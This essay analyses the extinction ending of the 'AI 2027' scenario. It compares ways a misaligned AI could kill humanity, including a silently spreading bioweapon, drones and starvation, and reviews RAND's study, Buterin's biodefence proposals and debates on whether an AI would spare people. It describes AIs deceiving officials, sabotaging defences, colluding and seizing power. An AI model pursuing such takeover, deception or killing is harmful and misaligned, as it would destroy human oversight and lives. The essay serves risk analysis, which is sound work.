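After the treaty, Consensus-1 has no rival AI and no longer needs human workers. For about three months in 2030, it builds around where people live, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, until the remaining humans become too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as those in bunkers and submarines.

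AI 2027 gives little detail about the bioweapon. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose a specific method because they wanted the whole story to be concrete, and they write that the project would have lost much of its value if they had simply claimed that a superintelligence would find some way to win. They also say they aren't particularly attached to this version of events. The weapon is therefore an example, and a critic who shows that it wouldn't work as described still has to consider what else Consensus-1 could use.

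### What a bioweapon offers that other methods don't

A bioweapon of this kind kills almost everyone at about the same time, so no country can learn from what has happened to another. It leaves factories, power stations and data centres undamaged. It also gives people no time to retaliate. Humans would lose a war by 2030, but a desperate government might launch any missiles it still controlled, and a few people could badly damage a power line. Consensus-1 has waited years to be more certain of winning, so it would probably want to avoid such attacks.

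Only the first row of this table comes from AI 2027. The others are rough judgements.

| Method | Time to kill most people | Damage to factories | What people could do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon | Hours, after a silent spread | None | Almost nothing, unless someone detects the infection |
| Nuclear war | Hours for the blasts, months or years for the famine | Severe | Fire any missiles they still control |
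| Drones | Days or weeks | Slight | Hide, shoot back and sabotage the grid |
| Starvation | Weeks or months | Slight, unless people attack them | Seize food stores, grow food and attack the machines |
| Slow displacement | Decades | None | A great deal, if they agree to resist |

Nuclear war would be a poor choice for an AI that depends on electronics and a working grid. Drones would do less damage, but they would have to reach eight billion people before most went into hiding. The AI could easily starve people, because by 2030 it runs so much of the economy, but they would have weeks to fight back and little to lose.

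Slow displacement would not need an attack. Factories and pollution would take more land each year until people had too little left to live on. People would have decades to respond, but there might never be a day when resistance seemed worth the risk.

These slower methods become more practical as the AI's control becomes more secure. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes this argument in reply to a RAND study discussed below. Once humans lose control, they will probably not regain it, so an AI could have billions of years to carry out its plan. The post adds that whoever controls a population can kill it even with simple technology, as past genocides have shown.

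By late 2029 in AI 2027, Consensus-1 has captured governments so thoroughly that most people wouldn't resist even if it turned on them. It could probably have used a slower method instead of a bioweapon. If the bioweapon couldn't work, that would change when and how people are killed more than the outcome.

The deaths come within hours, but the infection also has to spread around the world first, and a single laboratory that noticed something odd during that time could raise the alarm.

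### From mass death to extinction

According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce, to end the species. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says a complete argument for extinction must explain why nobody could intervene in time, why no group would survive, why survivors couldn't adapt, and why nobody could preserve or rebuild what they needed. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

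The table shows the difference, starting from a population of eight billion and a rough estimate of 32 million robots for mid-2030.

| Share killed | Survivors | Robots per survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million | 0.4 |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 4 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 40 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | 400 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 4,000 |

A weapon that killed 9,999 of every 10,000 people would leave about 800,000 alive, as many as live in a fairly large city. Making the weapon deadlier wouldn't necessarily kill the rest, because some people would never catch the infection. If one person in 10,000 avoided it by living on a remote island, working at a polar station or spending months at sea, the same number would survive a disease that killed everyone it infected.

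For everyone to die, AI 2027 therefore needs drones to find and kill the people who survive the bioweapon. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so 32 million robots would each have less than five square kilometres to search. The search could be much faster than that suggests, because satellites could rule out most of the desert and ice, and survivors would be easier to spot because they would have to light fires and grow food.

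Without robots, an AI would have no way to reach the survivors of a bioweapon, and it would also need people to keep the power on. The robot economy therefore matters more to the ending than the weapon does.

A few survivors might not be a threat to the AI. In the LessWrong discussion that Kokotajlo started about Buterin's essay, a commenter called Viliam imagined people hiding underground for decades. He thought the AI could ignore them, because they couldn't build anything that threatened it without revealing their location. In that case humans would have permanently lost control of the world but wouldn't be extinct, at least for a while.

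### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes their starting hypothesis in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

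Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI fired all of them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's usable farmland.

That finding applies to present arsenals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if industry became orders of magnitude larger, nuclear stockpiles could grow by a similar factor. An AI with a robot economy could build far more warheads, but using them would destroy much of what the robots had built.

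Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because people would move to cooler places, even the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are much more powerful than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. RAND calculated that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable for humans. The AI would have to evade international monitoring long enough to make them. That would be hard for an AI in hiding, but Consensus-1 has captured the governments that would do the monitoring.

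Pathogens were the closest match to AI 2027's scenario. Vermeer's team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of them that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main limitation was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would need another way to reach them. It would have to be very thorough, since even a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the world.

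But people would isolate themselves only if they knew about the danger. A pandemic that kills its first victims within days gives everyone else a warning. In AI 2027, nobody dies from the bioweapon until almost everyone is infected, so only people who were already isolated escape infection, and drones kill them afterward. Such a weapon largely avoids RAND's objection, provided that nobody detects it.

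RAND also identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them. In AI 2027, the AI gets all four, in a particular order.

| What RAND found an AI would need | How the AIs get it in AI 2027 |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the goal of keeping it safe, which includes removing threats; Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both earlier AIs |
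| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | Officials hand over weapons and factories in 2028 |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | Agent-5 wins trust from November 2027 |
| The ability to carry on without people | Robots replace human workers by 2030 |

The first row fits the story least well, because none of the AIs starts out wanting human extinction, and Consensus-1 kills people because they are in the way. The third capability matters only for part of the story, because an AI with enough robots no longer needs human helpers. An official who wanted to prevent the ending would therefore have to resist the AI's persuasion in 2027 or 2028, while the AI still depended on people.

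RAND's study is only partly reassuring. The team had hoped to show that AI could not cause human extinction, but it found at least two plausible scenarios in which it could. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult, and The Sociable summarised the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. But RAND's doubts concern an AI that has to work around human control, and by 2030 Consensus-1 has removed most of the obstacles that RAND counted on.

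Vermeer doesn't conclude that developers should stop building AI. He thinks people care too much about its benefits to give them up for an uncertain danger. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, improve surveillance for pandemics and invest in AI safety research.

### How much AI helps with biology now

In late 2025 of AI 2027, Agent-1 can offer substantial help to terrorists who want to design bioweapons. OpenBrain reassures the government that the model will refuse such requests. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks two years later, the newspaper also reports tests showing "off-the-charts bioweapons capabilities".

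Real companies have taken this danger seriously since 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with only basic technical training make bioweapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company claimed to have proof that its model would enable an attack.

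The best direct evidence is a randomised trial that Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published in early 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience practical biology tasks. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, so there was no detectable benefit overall. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance.

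This result suggests that practical skill was still a serious barrier for novices in 2025. It is weaker evidence about later models, and very little evidence about what experts could do with AI. It is hardly relevant to the attack in 2030, because Consensus-1 doesn't need to teach a novice anything. Consensus-1 has its own laboratories and robots, and is far better at science than any human expert.

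The trial is more relevant to whether terrorists could use AI in an attack before 2030. Such an attack could push governments to build defences that would later make Consensus-1's plan harder. Some planning has already begun. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on another RAND exercise and includes better biological surveillance and early warning in its list of capabilities for the government.

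### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin thinks such defences could prevent the AI's clean victory in AI 2027. In *My response to AI 2027*, he points out that medicine in the scenario has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, and argues that people in such a world should also be much better at stopping infections.

He proposes three kinds of defence that researchers are already developing. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light would clean the air in buildings. With automatic tests, people would learn within hours that they were infected, and other instruments would scan the environment for unfamiliar genetic sequences. Better ways to strengthen the immune system would make each exposure less likely to cause an infection.

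Buterin suggests that clean air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate testing by three and even a crude boost to immunity by 1.5. If the effects multiply, the total is

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18,

which is in the range of 10 to 20 that he gives. The usual measure of how contagious a disease is, called R₀, is the average number of people that each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks if that number falls below one. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, it is usually put at 12 to 18. Dividing by 18 gives between 0.67 and 1, so measles would die out or barely keep going. If each case led to only 0.67 more, 1,000 initial infections would lead to about 3,000 in total.

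The claim about measles fails at the lower end of Buterin's range, because dividing by 10 leaves between 1.2 and 1.8 new infections per case. The multiplication also assumes that nearly everyone has all three defences. A city with clean offices and crowded, unfiltered homes would get less than the full fourfold reduction.

Testing is the most important of the three against a weapon that spreads silently, because people stay at home when they know they are infected, and without symptoms they can only find out from a test. If the tests missed the new infection, the reduction would fall from 18-fold to 6-fold, and each case of something as contagious as measles would infect two or three more people. Buterin thinks the search for unfamiliar sequences would catch it, even if the attacker released several pandemics at once or used substances that were harmless until combined. If he is right, the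 infection would be detected during the silent spread, when the plan is most vulnerable.

Some of his other ideas are much more speculative. He imagines tiny filters inside the nose and lungs, and a wearable device that makes new medicines and injects them as soon as it detects a threat. He also mentions people who replace their bodies with robots and keep backup copies of their minds on Mars. His point is that these ideas are about as plausible as the technology AI 2027 imagines for 2030. He admits that the biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, but he thinks people could find a defence against those too.

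Yudkowsky's doubts about advance preparation apply here too. In the same LessWrong discussion, he noted that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in fast defences. They might do even less to prepare for a pandemic that an AI was planning in secret.

### Who would install the filters

Several people replied to Buterin that the defenders in AI 2027 would have to get their technology from the attacker. Abram Demski pointed out that all the best AIs in the story belong to the same coalition. They could fail to invent a defence that would stop their plan, or produce a poor version of it. Kokotajlo made the same argument about wearable protection. He would expect people to have it if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones, but in the race ending only OpenBrain's AIs and their offshoots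 are left to develop it.

Buterin would answer that the world's second-strongest AI could install the sensors, lamps and filters. In AI 2027, that AI is DeepCent-2, which has a secret agreement with Agent-5 and later merges with it. His proposal therefore needs a different balance of power from the one in the story. He acknowledges this when he argues that defence is unrealistic only if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

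Davidson thought that an AI holding back such defences might give itself away, whereas Kokotajlo expected it to escape suspicion. Each could be right about a different kind of defence. An AI could easily sabotage a new immune treatment, because few people would understand how it worked. Air filters would be harder to sabotage, because engineers have made them for decades and anyone with a cheap particle counter can check whether one is working. But on Buterin's figures, clean air alone would cut transmission only by a factor of four. That would stop a disease that normally spreads to three people per case, but not one as contagious as measles.

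Davidson argues that a six-month lag matters little when infrastructure takes years to build, and this applies to filters too. A slightly weaker AI would have time to install them while the stronger one was still building robots. This is a good reply if a trustworthy rival exists in 2028, but by 2030 the robots have already been built, and a six-month lag might be decisive.

Buterin names three conditions for defence to work. Local authorities must run physical security, so that Consensus-1 does not control all of it. Consensus-1 must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. It also must not control public discussion so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

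He is unusually optimistic about the second condition. AI could help attackers find many software flaws at first, but he expects developers to use the same tools to remove those flaws before release. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent AIs couldn't write secure code for a system that keeps people alive, superintelligence would be less powerful than AI 2027 assumes. The argument works only if some of those AIs are honest, because a disloyal one might write code with a single flaw that only it knew about.

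Kokotajlo doesn't think even secure systems would be enough. He wrote that France might have a power grid no AI could hack, but it would still have to defeat an army of robots made in America and China. Lukas Finnveden thought the American government might buy military AI from several companies, which would make it harder for one AI to control everything, unless those AIs colluded. Kokotajlo agreed that America could build its industry and weapons so that they were safe even if every OpenBrain AI was disloyal, but he thought it wouldn't, because that would slow America down in the race with China and officials had already decided to trust the AIs.

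People disagree in a similar way about AI risk in general. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares arguments from guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argued that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough and that advances in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, replied in effect that people get no second chance to develop a countermeasure after an existential disaster. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

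### Whether a partial failure would deter an attack

Defence can be useful without saving everyone. Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high probability of even partial failure would discourage it from attacking.

Whether it would depends on what happens after the failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that humans whom Consensus-1 leaves alone have a 0.1% chance of ever overthrowing it. An attack has a 50% chance of leaving a large number of survivors, who then defeat it with probability *s*. If complete success removes all danger to the AI, attacking lowers its total risk only when

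0.5 × *s* < 0.1%,

which means when *s* is below 0.2%. If the survivors had even a 1% chance of winning, attacking would raise the AI's risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, and it would do better to leave them alone.

In 2028, people still run most factories and might be able to cut off the data centres, so *s* could easily be above 1%. By mid-2030 Consensus-1 has an enormous robot army, and *s* could be far below 0.2%. Air filters would then save some lives at first without deterring the attack. Buterin's defences would deter an attack much better if people also kept some weapons, power stations and factories out of the AI's control.

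### A messier ending

Kokotajlo concedes part of Buterin's criticism. He has a gut feeling that the reality will be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, because history is usually messy. He and his coauthors were also under pressure to keep the story simple and short. He can imagine something more like a messy war than a single biological strike. He still thinks humans' prospects would be grim if their company and government trusted a deceptive superintelligence, because it would be more skilled than they are and in a stronger position.

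Demski wrote that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that humans could think of. That may be true, and it makes the details of the weapon less important. But it also makes the scenario harder to disprove, because showing that every known method would fail wouldn't rule out an unknown one. Another commenter, Gavin Runeblade, suspected that debates about particular methods are really about how much smarter than humans such an AI would be. Critics can more easily assess the machines' need for power, metal and time, because intelligence can't remove it altogether.

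*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar fictional route, in which a superintelligence creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humans become extinct. According to the paper, some readers may find the exact route unrealistic, but efforts to prevent such an outcome usually start earlier, by keeping AI from becoming superintelligent or by making sure a superintelligent AI is aligned.

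A war could still change how many people die and when. Fighting would damage power stations and chip plants that Consensus-1 needs, and people with some warning could scatter before the drones came. An AI that expected this would have a reason to wait, perhaps for several years after 2030, until it had more robots and enough spare factories to absorb the losses.

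## Whether the AI would kill people or keep them

By mid-2030 Consensus-1 has the means to kill everyone. AI 2027 gives the AI's motive in half a sentence, saying that the remaining humans have become too much of an impediment. Several researchers who take AI takeover seriously doubt that this would be enough reason to kill everyone.

### What remains in 2035

Consensus-1 preserves some traces of people. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 a memory bank also holds the genomes of all animals and plants, including humans. The Earth's surface has become data centres, laboratories and particle colliders. The AI has also engineered human-like creatures that sit in office-like places all day, watching readouts of the research and excitedly approving of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that these creatures are to humans what corgis are to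 wolves.

A footnote to the brain scans reads, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The joke depends on an old philosophical question about what makes someone the same person over time. One view is that memory and character make someone the same person, so people survive if a computer later runs an accurate copy of their brain. Another is that a person is a particular living body, so the copy is a new person with the original person's memories.

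A computer could also run two copies of the same brain at once. The copies would soon have different experiences and become two people, so it is hard to say that either is the one who died. Someone who favours the first answer can reply that people mainly want their memories and plans to continue in someone, even if the result is no longer "the same person".

On either view, nobody thinks or feels anything while a scan sits in storage, and AI 2027 never mentions reviving anyone. The scans might also be poor because the robots would have to work quickly. With roughly 32 million robots in mid-2030, each would have 250 brains to scan, or one every six minutes if it had to finish within a day, before the tissue decayed too far. Genomes preserve even less of an individual, since identical twins are two people with the same genome. An AI could grow new humans from the genomes, which would bring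 back the species but not anyone who was alive in 2030.

Estimates of how many people an AI would kill depend partly on whether people count as dead if the AI stores their brains or runs them on a computer as uploads. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt counts uploaded people as alive if they agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, and otherwise as dead. By that standard, nearly everyone in AI 2027 dies, because Consensus-1 asks nobody for consent and runs none of the scans. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects an AI to kill everyone, says that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. According to a discussion reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, he nevertheless considered adding a footnote to his predictions of death, to allow for stored brains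 that somebody might run later.

### Threat, obstacle or material

Consensus-1's reason for killing people comes from the goals of Agent-4, which training shaped around research, influence and survival. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-4 does not care about humanity's preferences "~at all", and compare this to how little most humans care about the preferences of insects. Agent-4 pursues the honesty and harmlessness in OpenBrain's rulebook only as means to other goals. Agent-5 and Consensus-1 both serve Agent-4's interests, so neither has a reason to keep people who are no longer useful.

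A mind like this could have three different motives for killing people, and each could lead it to do something less drastic instead.

| How the AI sees people | Whom it would have a reason to kill | What it could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| As a threat | Anyone who could fight, sabotage machines or build another AI | Disarm people and watch them |
| As an obstacle | People on land it wants, or who can't survive its pollution | Move them, or build elsewhere |
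| As material | Everyone in the end, along with animals and plants | Use rock, metal and sunlight |

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues for the first motive. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real danger to the first. He thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every attempt. A commenter disagreed, arguing that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with what it takes to keep the person alive. In AI 2027, the machines also run most of industry by 2030, so people would struggle to build a competing data centre in secret.

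The second motive is the one AI 2027 names. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares at length, thinks fast industrial growth would most plausibly kill people by accident, by wrecking the climate. He thinks this is more likely than the often-discussed scenario in which an AI builds a shell of solar collectors around the Sun and leaves the Earth to freeze.

For the third motive, Soares quotes Yudkowsky's line that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Human bodies would add very little to the AI's supply of material. Eight billion people weigh about 400 million tons, and by 2035 Consensus-1 has launched trillions of tons of planetary material into space. Even one trillion tons is 2,500 times the weight of humanity. Soares adds that the AI could burn the whole biosphere for fuel. He estimates from memory that this would release about ten times the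 energy that the same area receives from the Sun in a day. If he is right, an AI that covered the ground with perfect solar panels would collect as much in ten days.

The insect comparison fits the second motive well. Builders kill the ants under a new road without hating them, but they don't search the nearby woods for the rest. Consensus-1 does search for survivors, even though people in bunkers and submarines take up almost no land and don't block any solar panels. AI 2027's stated motive therefore explains why Consensus-1 would clear the cities, but not why it would hunt down the last survivors. It would do that only if it still saw them as a threat or wanted no humans left for some other reason.

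### What it would cost to leave people alone

The Earth has a radius *r* of about 6,400 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres (*d*) from the Sun. Sunlight spreads over a sphere of that radius, and the Earth blocks a disc of it, so its share is

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that captured all the rest of the Sun's light could leave the Earth exactly as bright as it is now.

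Consensus-1 could also keep people alive with far fewer resources. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Farms would need more because crops waste most of the light that falls on them. A good maize field yields about ten tons per hectare a year, or roughly half a watt of food energy per square metre. At that rate, feeding eight billion people would take about 1.6 million square kilometres, just over 1% of the world's land. Consensus-1 could therefore feed everyone a diet of mostly maize without giving up much, even before it had any other planet.

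In the long run, an AI with many stars would lose little by giving up some of the light from one of them. The main drawback of keeping people would be delay, because the AI would have to build more slowly or more cleanly to keep the Earth habitable. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and Greenblatt gives a similar estimate. On Ord's figures, a month's delay would make an AI lose about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could reach. The AIs have already lost 30 times as much by waiting so long before the betrayal.

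The resources an AI would need to keep people depend on how it keeps them. Redwood Research estimates that preserving the Earth's environment would take probably less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth or less. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 uses even less than that because it stores the brain scans without running them.

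### Why a slight concern might be enough

An AI would not have to care about people very much to keep them alive, because doing so would take so little of its resources. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that on protecting nature, on avoiding the deaths of people they mostly don't care about, or on respecting gods they doubt exist. He therefore thinks Soares has to defend the very strong claim that a powerful AI would care less than this about the civilisation that made it.

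In a longer comment, Christiano defines kindness narrowly as respect for the preferences of weak creatures that already exist. He estimates that humans would give more than a millionth of their resources to it. Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, and a single example is weak evidence, but he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less kind. A mind with many conflicting preferences is also more likely to have at least one that is kind.

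Yudkowsky has answered that human kindness came from a long series of accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thinks this list supports his view, because if ten separate accidents each made humans kinder, other minds will probably have accidents of their own that do the same. Developers also train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for treating users well.

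He finds it more convincing to argue that evolution stopped shaping humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more intelligent. Long training could remove a trace of kindness, but only if kindness made the AI worse at its tasks. Something like this happens in AI 2027. Agent-3 first learns to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, but its training for difficult tasks then distorts that character. More of the same training makes that character unrecognisable in Agent-4.

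Agent-5's design makes a slight concern for people even less likely to save them. Christiano's argument is strongest for minds with a messy mix of goals, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to have one clear goal. Any trace of kindness in Agent-4 would save people only if Agent-5 counted it among Agent-4's wants and ranked it above removing a possible threat. The merger with the Chinese AI improves the odds a little, because that AI has drives of its own. If each AI had a 50% chance of some concern for people (an invented figure), and the chances were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one had it. But the two AIs had similar training, so if one lacks concern for people, the other may well lack it too.

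### Whether somebody else might pay

An indifferent AI might still keep people if somebody rewarded it. It might meet aliens who cared about other species, and trade them living humans for something it wanted. Some philosophers and AI researchers also discuss acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. For example, a civilisation that had kept control of its AI could run simulations of AIs that falsely believed they had taken over, and reward those that spared their makers. A real AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare humans.

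Greenblatt takes these possibilities seriously because only a few rich civilisations would need to care. Soares has found one version, ECL, "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely, but he thinks it plausible that an AI would sell stored brains to aliens. A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes put the chance of an AI caring because of its training at only about 1%, trade with humans in other branches of reality at 1%, and trade with aliens at 5–10%.

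In AI 2027, this trade would be very far off. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention theoretical reasons to expect no aliens for another 50 million light years beyond the edge of the galaxy. An AI that expected to wait 50 million years to trade would have little reason to feed eight billion people in the meantime. It could store their brain scans and genomes instead, as Consensus-1 does. Hopes of trade therefore explain the memory bank better than they explain why anyone would stay alive.

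### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all living people will die on average, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction within 300 years. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but he shows how he reached the figures.

He gives an 85% chance that AIs will have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a small motivation won't be enough. The chance that the motivation exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or about 68%. He also gives a 30% chance of a strong motivation, which would overcome some of the remaining problems, and some AIs might not want to expand quickly. After adjusting for these possibilities, he adds up the chances of extinction from three causes.

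| Cause of extinction, if AIs take over | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion destroys the human habitat | 15% |
| AIs want to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| Killing people helps AIs to take or keep power | 5% |

These add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

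In a comment under Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone, which implies a 33% chance of extinction. He later lowered the chance of more than 99% dying to perhaps 20%. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%. These estimates can't settle the question, because nobody has observed a takeover and each input is a guess. But they show that someone can expect an AI takeover to be extremely deadly and still think extinction is unlikely.

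### A small cost to a mind that doesn't care

The Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to $77 for Bernard Arnault, the French luxury goods magnate, who was worth $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that gives him no reason to do it. Similarly, an AI with no interest in humans would lose very little by letting sunlight through to the Earth, but it would get nothing in return.

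People couldn't buy the light either. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently, but Yudkowsky argues that this assumes both countries will go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but the work many of them could do was worth less than their hay. If a superintelligence could make more from the sunlight than people could offer for it, it would gain more by taking the light than by trading.

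This refutes the view that the size of the solar system is enough to protect the Earth. Yudkowsky intends it as a narrow reply, and it doesn't address Christiano's claim that the AI would probably care slightly about people. Soares says his own post is similarly narrow, explaining why a truly indifferent AI would kill people. He has separate reasons for expecting indifference, and thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

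He also doubts that a tiny bit of care would produce anything people want. An AI might satisfy people's preferences by granting wishes, but only the most careful people would avoid ruining themselves with their wishes. It would also have to decide what to do about a baby, whose wishes don't include growing up. Soares suspects humans would have the same problem. If he could make every fish happy for $5, he would rather spend the money turning them into creatures that understood friendship. According to *Niceness is unnatural*, human niceness depends on so many details that a very different mind would probably fill them in differently, and people might not recognise the result as nice.

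Christiano thinks this makes ordinary decency sound much harder than it is. When people try to help someone who hates the proposed help, they usually try something else. An AI could notice that humans object to being killed without having a complete theory of what they would want after long reflection. In the exchange reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive but warp them.

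Oliver Habryka raised a different problem in that discussion. An AI might start with something like human kindness but, after thinking about it long enough, see no reason to favour people who are already alive over others it could create. If it had learned from internet text, its ideal human might be a mind extremely good at producing such text.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 has a drive connected with people, and this drive gives it a reason to replace them with the office creatures. Its training rewarded it for impressing the systems that graded its work, so it came to value approval, among other things. An AI that wanted approval for its own sake would get more of it from creatures bred to be impressed than from real people, who approve only some of the time and ask awkward questions. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's figures expected almost the same outcome, with crude simulated humans saying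 "amazing work" around the clock.

The comparison with corgis leaves room for humans to survive, because people bred dogs without killing every wolf. Wolves still exist, partly because some people want wolves as well as dogs. Whether humans survived alongside their replacements would depend on whether Agent-4 wanted to keep them too.

### Whether Consensus-1 needs to kill anyone

In AI 2027, the AI is unusually free to spare people because they are hardly a threat to it by 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote about space that if the Earth were special to Agent-4, it could preserve the planet and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead.

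The scenario also lacks most of the conditions that lead other researchers to expect mass deaths. Christiano thinks the most likely cause is a conflict between powerful AIs, in which one that stopped to protect people would lose ground to the others, but in AI 2027 the two strongest AIs have merged. He also worries about weak AIs that need to kill or threaten people to win, whereas Consensus-1 inherits its power from AIs that people trusted. Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI might refuse to wait even a month, but Consensus-1 is patient.

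What remains is the choice between the risk of attacking and the risk of leaving people alone, with the cost of delay added. Let *a* be the chance that the attack backfires and costs Consensus-1 everything, *h* the chance that people left alone would eventually defeat it, and *d* the share of the future that it loses because people slow it down. Since all three are small, attacking is better for it roughly when

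*h* + *d* > *a*.

A delay of one year makes *d* one in five billion, and a delay of a thousand years makes it one in five million. If the attack had even a one in a million chance of backfiring, avoiding either delay would not be worth the risk. For an AI as patient as Consensus-1, the damage people could do matters far more than the land they occupy. AI 2027 therefore gives Consensus-1 the weaker of two reasons to kill people. It would have a stronger reason if it thought that humans might still build a rival or sabotage it during the next million years, and that killing them now was safer than guarding them.

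The result changes if Agent-4 wants the Earth itself. Christiano allows that an AI might care about turning this particular planet into a giant data centre, and in 2035 Agent-4's data centres and laboratories cover the Earth's surface. If Agent-4 strongly preferred to have them here, sparing people would mean giving up something it valued, in addition to the small number of galaxies lost to delay. AI 2027 doesn't say whether Agent-4 has this preference.

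Consensus-1 doesn't need to kill anyone to keep growing. It kills people because sparing them would take a small share of its resources, and AI 2027 gives it almost no reason to give that up. The difference between caring very little about people and not caring at all, which people often overlook, could decide whether everyone dies, because sparing them would take only one part in billions of the AI's resources.

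### Dead, powerless or captive

If Consensus-1 left people alone, they would probably go on living much as they do in AI 2027's version of 2029. They have cures for most diseases, a luxurious basic income and extremely good entertainment, and their leaders still go to work. But they have no power, so this way of life would last only as long as the AI allowed it.

Captivity would be worse. An AI could move people into shelters while it used the rest of the planet, keep a few of them for study, or alter people until they approved of everything it did. Greenblatt counts such changes as death if they are drastic enough and people haven't agreed to them, and he notes that some outcomes could be worse than death.

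In all of these outcomes, humans have lost control for good and the AI decides what happens to the rest of the universe. Greenblatt therefore thinks his disagreement with people who expect certain extinction shouldn't much change what anybody does. Christiano finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Soares cares mostly about what happens to the wider universe, and says he hasn't thought much about whether people might survive in a small part of it.

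A commenter under Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who warns them of certain death should have good grounds for believing in it. Soares denied that his warnings were misleading, and suspects that people would care more about the wider future if they thought about it. Christiano also thinks it is bad tactics to argue that death is certain. In his view, this adds little to the case against a takeover and draws people who worry about AI into disputes where they look unreasonable.

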